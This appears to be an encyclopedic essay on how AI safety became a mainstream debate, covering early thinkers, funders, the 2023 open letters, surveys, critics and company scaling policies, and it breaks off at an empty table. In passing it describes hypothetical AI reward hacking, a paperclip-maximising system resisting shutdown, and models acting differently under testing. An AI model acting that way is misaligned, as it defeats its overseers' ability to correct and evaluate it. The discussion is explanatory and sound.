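# How AI safety entered mainstream debate, and how an organised opposition to its regulation arose

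## Background: the people, the terms and the years before 2023

AI safety is research and policy that aim to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including deliberate misuse and a loss of human control over the systems. Until about 2015 it was mainly the concern of a small circle of philosophers, programmers and donors, many of whom knew each other from the same internet forums. By 2026 company boards, heads of government and candidates for the US Congress were arguing about it. From 2023 a number of investors, technology firms and officials opposed binding safety rules, arguing that they would do more harm than good. These opponents then built a lobby and later put money into elections. Many of them say they want some regulation, usually a light federal law to replace the various state laws.

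### Safety and ethics

The simplest definition of AI safety is work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that definition appealing but argue that it fits badly with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. It would include fixing a racist hiring algorithm, for example, but few people in the field use the term that way. They usually mean work on severe harms, such as engineered pandemics or AI systems that their makers can no longer correct or switch off. The most severe is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its future prospects.

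AI ethics is a separate research tradition from AI safety, concerned with harms that AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of labour. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both traditions took their present shape from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to adopt AI. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces AI safety to concern about extinction, and the study of fairness in machine learning to concern about inequity. Safety researchers think on long time-scales and spend much effort on forecasting. One prompt for fairness research was an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into racial inequalities in software that courts used in decisions about pretrial detention.

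The two fears lead to different laws. People who fear a loss of control want the few companies that train the most capable models to have duties that apply before release, because the harm might be irreversible. Those who fear discrimination want duties on anyone who uses software to make decisions about people, such as employers, banks and police departments, largely regardless of the model's size.

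Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sum up the difference between AI safety and AI ethics as control versus justice. They describe a continuing dispute in which ethics researchers complain that talk of speculative catastrophe draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, while safety researchers complain that calls for justice are often too vague for engineers to act on. They analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. This figure should be read with caution because they sorted the papers by keyword, and they also found that 51% of researchers with at least two papers had published in both fields.

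### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. That definition is of little use to legislators, who must decide which companies a law covers before anyone knows what those companies' next models can do. The common workaround is to apply the law to any model whose training compute, the total number of additions and multiplications used to train it, exceeds a fixed threshold. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations.

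To see how high that is, compare it with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. A standard approximation puts training compute at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The six arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and its developers trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so the total is 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or roughly 3.15 × 10^23 operations. A developer reaches 10^26 only with about 317 times as much. (The European Union's AI Act uses a lower line, 10^25, which is about 32 GPT-3s.)

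The method is attractive because a company can work out the number in advance, and nobody crosses the line by accident, since computing on that scale costs a great deal of money. Its weakness is that compute is only a proxy for a model's ability. As training methods improve, developers get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed line can miss a dangerous model. As chips get cheaper, the line will also start to catch ordinary models.

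### The American rules

Both Congress and the fifty state legislatures can regulate AI companies, and a state's law can apply to companies based elsewhere if they do business in that state. Where federal and state law conflict, federal law overrides state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress decides how far preemption goes. Under "floor" preemption, the federal rule is a minimum and stricter state laws remain in force. Congress can also bar the states from going further, and it does not have to replace their rules with a strong federal one.

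To become federal law, a bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives and in the Senate and then, normally, the president's signature. In practice, most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 senators can block them. Certain budget bills are exempt from the 60-vote rule if they deal chiefly with taxes and spending. People who want an AI provision passed therefore keep trying to attach it to a budget bill, or to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as something it has to pass.

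Presidents who cannot get a law through Congress, or do not want to wait for one, can issue executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies. An order can tell agencies what to buy or study, or how to use powers Congress has already given them. It cannot by itself repeal a state law or create new duties for private companies, and the next president can cancel it with a signature.

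Federal law caps one person's donations to a candidate at $3,500 per election in the 2025–26 cycle. Since two court rulings in 2010, political committees known as super PACs have been able to raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as they give nothing to candidates and do not coordinate their spending with them. Super PACs must report their donors, but some nonprofits, chiefly those that the tax code classes as "social welfare" organisations, need not name theirs to the public. These nonprofits may do political work if it is not their main activity. They may also give to super PACs, whose public filings then list the nonprofit but not the original donor.

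### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and "Superintelligence"

People worried about machines escaping human control long before AI safety became a field. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that more capable machines brought the catastrophe of machine dominance closer. Continuous discussion began only around 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2009 he started LessWrong, the forum where much of the early debate took place. By then, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford.

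Their central concept was superintelligence, a machine more effective than people at pursuing virtually any goal. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), Pueyo, an outside critic, traces the framing of the whole debate to a text Yudkowsky wrote in 2001. In this framing, the first superintelligence will be either friendly or hostile, depending on the goals its makers give it. According to Pueyo, most writers expect the best or the worst imaginable result, with little in between.

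In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent machine might pursue a pointless goal. Whatever the goal, the machine will be better able to achieve it if it stays switched on and gathers resources. In his best-known example, a system whose only goal is to make paperclips has reason, without any malice, to resist shutdown and to turn everything within reach into paperclips, including people. If machines surpass human ability quickly, their makers may get only one attempt at setting the goal.

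Much of the later disagreement is about whether that last step is right, and whether real systems will pursue a single goal so relentlessly. Pueyo objects instead that this framing turns a political problem into a technical one, by reducing it to whether the machine does what its programmer intended. In his thought experiment, engineers solve the technical problem completely, but the machines serve firms competing for growth in a lightly governed market, and the result is still ruinous for most people.

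### Puerto Rico and the first research agenda

AI safety reached mainstream computer science in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, gathered leading AI researchers from universities and industry in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for its first conference (Galef, *January 2015 Newsletter*, 2015). To encourage candour, the organisers admitted no journalists and let nobody share a speaker's remarks without permission (Future of Life Institute, *AI conference*, 2015). An open letter followed within days, dated 11 January, with over 70 initial signatories (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). More than 8,000 people eventually signed it (Belfield, *Activism by the AI Community*, 2020).

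The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists among its signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who later became the most prominent scientists to warn of catastrophe, and Yann LeCun, who became one of the best-known sceptics. Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also signed. The text called only for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and on avoiding "potential pitfalls", and did not mention extinction. A researcher who thought Bostrom's argument was nonsense could still sign it, which probably helps to explain why the list was so long.

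Musk drew a stronger conclusion from it. On 15 January the institute announced that he was giving it $10 million for a research programme. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". CSER (2015) reported that most of the money was for technical work. By July, according to Fortune (2015), 37 research groups had shared $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) records that one grant, of £1 million, went to Bostrom's institute and its Cambridge counterpart.

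What the field still lacked was a list of things for an ordinary machine-learning researcher to do. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, supplied one. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, and they illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean.
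- Reward hacking: rewarded for seeing no mess, it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should bin sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can only rarely ask a person which is which.
- Safe exploration: while trying out mopping strategies, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits that were fine in the office are dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues deliberately left superintelligence out of their paper, writing that extreme scenarios were unnecessary and could lead to imprecise speculation. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which Google published alongside the paper, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". Yet these researchers overlapped with the people who worried about extreme scenarios. Open Philanthropy, which cared about AI safety because of those scenarios,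 welcomed the paper and disclosed that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisers. The engineering language got the field taken seriously, but apparently also led researchers to say less about existential risk. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) still opened by remarking that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length.

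### OpenAI and Anthropic

Some of the people who worried about advanced AI decided to build it. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, with the stated aim that AI should benefit everyone. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, claims that the safety movement's own writings inspired Altman to do it. In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm to raise the money needed for large models. Dario Amodei, the first-named author of *Concrete Problems*, was by then one of its research leaders. He left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues, including his co-author Chris Olah, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic as a company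 that would put safety first.

Both times, the reasoning was roughly that if someone was going to build powerful AI anyway, it was better for careful people to do it first. The weak point is the assumption that it would be built anyway, since each new laboratory gives the others a reason to hurry. Whether or not the reasoning was sound, people who had publicly warned about the technology were now running two of the leading AI companies, a fact their opponents would later emphasise.

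### Effective altruism and FTX

Much of the money for research outside the companies came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks to do the most good by evidence and reasoning. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers at Oxford, and its early followers gave mainly to global health charities. Some then adopted longtermism, the view that the interests of future people should weigh heavily in what we do now. If 10^16 people might yet live, then lowering the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million saves an expected 10^8 lives, far more than most charities could hope to save. But this conclusion depends entirely on a probability too small for anyone to measure. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine, quotes Berkey, an early effective altruist, as saying that under longtermism global poverty becomes "a rounding error". The same article credits longtermists with an early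 success in identifying pandemics as a major risk by 2014 and funding preparedness research before COVID-19.

The largest funder was Open Philanthropy (since 2025, Coefficient Giving). Its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* states that its money comes mainly from Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million, but this appears to be an outside tally and is best treated as a rough figure.

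These funds also supported forums, career advice and prize competitions that drew people into AI safety, mostly outside the universities. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* illustrates the path with a hypothetical student who joins a reading group on *Superintelligence*, moves on to the web forums, and ends up building language models at a technology company while reading safety papers in the evenings. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by working outside academia, the community avoided some of its drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Academic critics are harsher. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, links the movement's ideas to eugenics. Political opponents later alleged that EA money steers policy.

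In 2022 a second very rich donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, began giving through the FTX Future Fund. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was probably the best-known effective altruist. FTX also invested about $500 million in Anthropic. On 11 November 2022 FTX filed for bankruptcy. Billions of dollars in customers' deposits were missing, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

The Future Fund dissolved. Its past giving is hard to total. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts its grants only up to August 2022 and warns that many of them may never have reached the recipients. People in the movement estimated that the collapse had removed potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year in expected funding for longtermist causes. The damage to EA's reputation may have lasted longer. Its defenders could say that one man had committed a crime that the movement's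 principles forbade. Its critics answered that they had been warning about exactly this habit of justifying means by enormous expected benefits. From then on, anyone who wanted to discredit AI safety could bring up its association with a convicted fraudster.

On 30 November, nineteen days after the bankruptcy filing, OpenAI released a chatbot called ChatGPT on the web as a free "research preview". Within a week it had more than a million users.

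## The 2023 open letters and the growth of an academic field

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT, while Microsoft and Google hurried to put chatbots into their search engines. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference and called for research in a 2015 open letter, published another letter, in which it asked the companies to stop.

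### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to halt, for at least six months, the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The letter also called for permanent measures, including a regulator for AI, tracking of large computing facilities and liability for harm. Its reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization".

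The request was narrower than many readers assumed. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on sale. The pause would have affected only the handful of companies that could train anything larger than GPT-4.

Early signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures. A day after the letter came out, Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. None of the leading companies later paused. Altman later said the letter lacked technical detail. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short, and called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt. Musk had registered his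 own new AI company earlier that month, which made it easy to suspect his motives.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who distrusted the AI companies at least as much as the signatories did. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth researcher. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell objected that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The four replied jointly through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but called its talk of "powerful digital minds" fearmongering and hype that hid exploited workers, stolen data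 and the growing power of a few firms. They wanted laws forcing developers to disclose their training data and making them accountable for what their products do.

Their complaint that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was a little unfair, since it mentioned propaganda and proposed watermarking. But they were right that it described the danger mainly as something machines would do, and said little about what companies were already doing.

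For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), emailed 143 of the pause letter's earliest signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. These signatories wanted attention from regulators and the public, or an excuse for developers to be careful. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, said, "The pause letter gives some cover to companies for being cautious." Many worried more about misinformation, lost jobs or concentrated power than about extinction. The study shows that a signature was poor evidence of what the signatory believed, but it cannot show how common each motive was, because it was a course paper without peer review and only about a quarter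 of the people contacted replied.

### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a single 22-word sentence stating that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories at launch.

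The list differed from the March one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei) among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton, professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders did not sign.

The main reason for the difference is probably that the sentence asked nobody to do anything. Altman could call reducing the risk of extinction a priority and keep training models, which he could hardly have done after signing the March letter. Brevity also helped, because someone who accepted the risk but disliked the proposed pause, or the letter's questions about minds that might "replace us", had nothing else to object to. The organisers meant to remove such obstacles. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement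 on AI Risk* gives its purpose as overcoming the difficulty of voicing concern about the most severe risks, and the forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, describes moving the subject into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can hold in public without embarrassment. In a comment on the announcement, a signatory of the March letter welcomed names who had not been very vocal before, such as the philosopher David Chalmers and the climate writer Bill McKibben.

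Timing partly explains Hinton's case, because in March he still worked at Google and did not want to criticise it in public. He resigned at the start of May.

Sceptics immediately asked whether the statement was advertising, a question that the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) put in its headline. A company that calls its product a possible danger to humanity is also calling it extraordinarily powerful. This may help explain why executives were comfortable signing the statement, but it explains little about why Hinton, Bengio or the pandemic researchers signed, since they had no chatbot to sell. Altman had also published his fears before OpenAI existed, and people can believe a warning while profiting from it.

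### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement that made a stronger demand. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". One signatory stressed in an Asia Times article that this was not a temporary pause.

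Hinton and Bengio signed again. But the newer names were what drew attention: Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, the former strategist to Donald Trump. The institute's own account by Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also lists evangelical leaders, a papal adviser and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatures soon after the launch, and by August 2026 the count had reached 134,015. The three company heads who signed in May 2023 did not sign this time. As Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* pointed out, their companies were racing to build the very thing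 the statement would prohibit. (Transformer discloses that the institute funds its publisher.)

Russell described this as a proposal to require adequate safety measures before building something that its own developers consider a possible cause of extinction, and denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense". His description of the logic is fair, since drug companies must also show that their products are safe before selling them. But drug trials are judged by an agency, and nobody had said who would judge whether scientists had reached consensus on superintelligence. Given how much AI researchers disagree, the prohibition could last indefinitely, which some signatories would presumably be happy with.

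### What AI researchers expect

Open letters attract signatures from people who already agree with them. AI Impacts, a small Berkeley research group that gets much of its funding from effective altruist sources, has tried to find out what the rest of the field thinks by surveying researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In each survey, it asked how likely it was that machines able to outperform humans at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, giving human extinction as the example.

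| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Median answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, describes the last of these surveys. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The median estimate was 5%, and most respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

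Of those invited, 85% did not respond, and people who fear AI may have been more likely to do so. To reduce this effect, the invitations gave few clues about the subject. As a rough lower bound, if everyone who did not respond would have answered zero, 6% to 8% of all those invited would still give the worst outcomes at least a one in ten chance.

I would worry more about the numbers themselves.

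Respondents gave a median probability of 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Different respondents, asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%, even though the second event is a special case of the first and so cannot be more likely. The timing forecasts have a similar flaw. Respondents put the even-odds date for machines outperforming humans at every task at 2047, but the date for full automation of all occupations at 2116, although the two are nearly the same achievement. The surveys are good evidence that concern about catastrophe is common among AI researchers, but these inconsistencies make them a weak guide to how likely a catastrophe is.

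### Counting the field

The best count of safety papers comes from *Whose Safety?*, a paper by critics of the field. It used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten large conferences by title and abstract. It found 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The sharpest rise came just after the open letters, from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024. In 2025 safety overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers.

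That last comparison depends heavily on definitions. The margin is 69 papers, and a slightly different definition of safety could reverse it. Roytburg and Miller, who used a broader definition and a different set of conferences, found 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics over the whole period. The growth is far too large to be a result of how papers were classified.

Staff numbers have grown more slowly. Stephen McAleese, a writer on the LessWrong forum, estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, roughly 600 of them in technical research. He built these figures from lists of organisations and guesses about their staff, so they probably miss many university researchers.

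The public case for the field emphasises scenarios like those in the open letters, but few peer-reviewed safety papers focus on them. *Whose Safety?* found that 72% of safety papers deal with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training. Only 28 of 2,182 deal mainly with controlling untrustworthy systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. This count may understate the relevant work, because conference papers leave out much of what companies and nonprofits publish themselves, and interpretability may well help to detect a deceptive model.

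Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) conclude in *AI Safety for Everyone* that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, and that tying it to extinction drives away researchers who could contribute. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work up to 1 November 2023, added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones, and cut the 2,783 candidates to 383. They sorted these by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when its input is slightly corrupted. The smallest concerned undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that resist correction, and only some papers in that group discussed existential risk directly.

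Their search terms partly determined this result. They looked for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" commonly describes systems that cope with noisy data. They acknowledge excluding LessWrong and most preprints, where much of the work on existential risk appears. The review shows that a large body of safety research owes nothing to Bostrom or Yudkowsky, but not which part of the field has more influence on companies and governments.

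In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how the AI safety community produces and spreads knowledge in four areas: career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They found that the four reinforce each other, so newcomers take the same assumptions with them into companies and government offices. The study is a close reading by outsiders and has no comparison group. Economists and climate scientists also train newcomers to share their assumptions, but if Ahmed and colleagues are right, AI safety differs because a few like-minded donors paid for most of the four areas.

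Co-authorship patterns show a divide between safety and ethics researchers, though a less stark one than Roytburg and Miller's 83.1% figure suggests. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two groups and found that the best-connected 1% of authors sat on 58.0% of them. They interpret this as a fragile connection that depends on a few people, but the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the general structure of co-authorship networks. Better evidence of separation is that chains of up to five steps connect only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, against 21.5% with random labels. In a 2026 survey of 93 researchers, *Studying People to Study AI* also found that those with a technical background collaborated less across disciplines.

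The quality of safety research is also a concern. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) points out that safety researchers have to prove that a system will *not* do something, which is unusually hard. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, researchers can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is under one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and even those are worthless if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. He coded this small sample alone, and by his own margin of error the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 27.8%.

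### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to an official summary of the science. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and Bengio chairs it. About a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. A second edition followed in February 2026.

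People often compare the International AI Safety Report to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but governments do not approve its text line by line and its writers make no policy recommendations, which leaves them free to record disagreement. The 2025 edition reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible and others considered it likely, but that experts broadly agreed the systems of the time could not yet cause it. This is much more cautious than the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the report's chair had signed in May 2023.

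Roytburg and Miller complain that the report largely neglects bias and fairness. This is too strong for the first edition, which had a section on bias, though it focused more on catastrophic risks. The report's writers also admit that some of the evidence is thin. For instance, they ask for better records of harm from deepfakes and for experiments on manipulation by AI.

### The academic objections

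The academic critics are a separate group from the firms and donors who fight safety regulation. Gebru and her co-authors want tougher rules than most safety researchers have asked for, and want them to cover more companies. They disagree with those researchers about which harms the rules should address and who gets to decide.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the most sweeping attack in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace them to early twentieth-century eugenics, through a shared belief in ranking people by intelligence and improving the species. They argue that the promise of utopia and the threat of extinction both encourage people to be the first to build superintelligence, because both make it seem the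 most important thing in history. The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic fits this part of the argument fairly well.

The usual reply is that an idea's origins do not determine whether it is true. Bostrom did help to found a transhumanist association in the 1990s, but his argument about machines' goals has to be judged on its merits. The genealogy does not fit everyone either. Hinton and Bengio came to their fears after decades in ordinary computer science, and many of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees did not expect an apocalypse. The objection is more convincing as an explanation of who set the agenda. A small group with similar backgrounds and the same donors decided early which harms counted as catastrophic, and they did not include racial discrimination. *Whose Safety?* found no safety paper whose abstract named Black communities, although its definition of safety excludes most work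 on bias, which it counts as ethics.

Critics also make the more practical objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Safety advocates have sometimes invited this objection. When asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, answered that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter".

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the charge in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate social harms or its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about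 immediate harms. Every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

The experiment is weaker evidence about legislators' time and donors' money, which are limited and are mainly what the critics mean. The paper counts offer a partial check. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed at 5% to 7% of the total while safety grew, so safety did not shrink the older field. Nobody knows how much ethics would have grown otherwise. No comparable test exists for legislation, where the distraction charge remains most plausible.

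Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, disputes the danger itself. He argues that language models do not understand the physical world, cannot really plan and will not lead to human-level intelligence. In his view, designing safeguards for superintelligence now is therefore like making jet engines safe before anyone has invented them. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, and thinks engineers will choose the goals of future machines and can build in limits. On regulation, he is closer to the industry opposition than the other critics are, because he opposes rules on research and development and defends the free release of models.

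Some of LeCun's predictions have proved wrong. In 2022 he said that no model trained on text alone would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, but chatbots could soon answer that question. This does not refute his broader claim about language models, but it is a reason not to rest safety on it. Bostrom's paperclip machine, moreover, is dangerous without any wish to dominate. LeCun is also confident that engineers can build in reliable limits, but alignment researchers say they have not solved that problem, though they have more time to do so if he is right about language models.

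*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, probably offers the most useful alternative. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because developers must turn new methods into products and organisations must change how they work before they benefit. This process is slower still in fields where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked good in development but missed two-thirds of cases in use. They also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a clever system can do only what people give it the access to do, and that people can audit, restrict and monitor it without first solving alignment.

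Those who fear a sudden superintelligence want to limit who can build the strongest models. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI leads them to prefer resilience instead, meaning defences that work no matter who has the technology, such as better cybersecurity and stronger public institutions. They think restricting access would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone else badly prepared when the restrictions fail.

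The argument is weak for some uses of AI that need not wait for hospitals and factories to change. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it has trained it, and criminals can adopt one without going through a procurement process. If AI speeds up AI research enough, capabilities could advance far ahead of the slow spread through the economy on which the argument relies. Late in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor discussed this with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Together they published a list of points on which they agreed, among other things that alignment is unsolved, that companies should face transparency and auditing requirements, and that governments should watch for an AI company secretly automating its own research.

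## Company safety policies: adoption, loosening and the call for binding rules

The leading AI companies had already been writing their own safety rules for two years when Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the *AI 2027* writers that AI companies should be audited. In these frontier safety policies, a company states in advance which abilities would make a new model dangerous and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a British government summit that November, it acknowledged that the idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities.

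### How Anthropic's policy worked

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) covered only catastrophes, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have happened without the model. It sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at level 2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to help anyone do much harm.

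A model reached level 3 if it gave people substantially more help in causing a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, than they could get from search engines and textbooks. It also reached level 3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could gather resources and copy itself without human help. Testers had to count any ability that someone could unlock for less than 1% of the cost of training, because a thief could probably remove the model's refusals for less than that.

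A model's abilities grow while it trains, so a company that tests too rarely could miss the model passing a threshold. Anthropic therefore promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute, adjusted for improvements in method), and every three months. It aimed to design the tests to give warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would arise. For example, if the danger would arise at 6 units, the warning would come at 1. A model tested at 0.99 units would not trigger the warning, but it would be tested again by 3.96 units, before it reached 6.

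The sixfold buffer was partly a guess. A year later Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it had finished one round of testing three days late. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk. It removed the sixfold figure from the second version of the policy because the science of testing could not yet support it.

If a model reached level 3, Anthropic could train it further only after securing its weights (the trained parameters) well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. The company could release the model only if leading experts failed to get serious help from it after spending dozens of hours on each dangerous subject.

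Anthropic promised to pause training if the security was not ready. If a model had already passed the level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with its own AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

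### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both kept Anthropic's basic design, with some differences in the first versions:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
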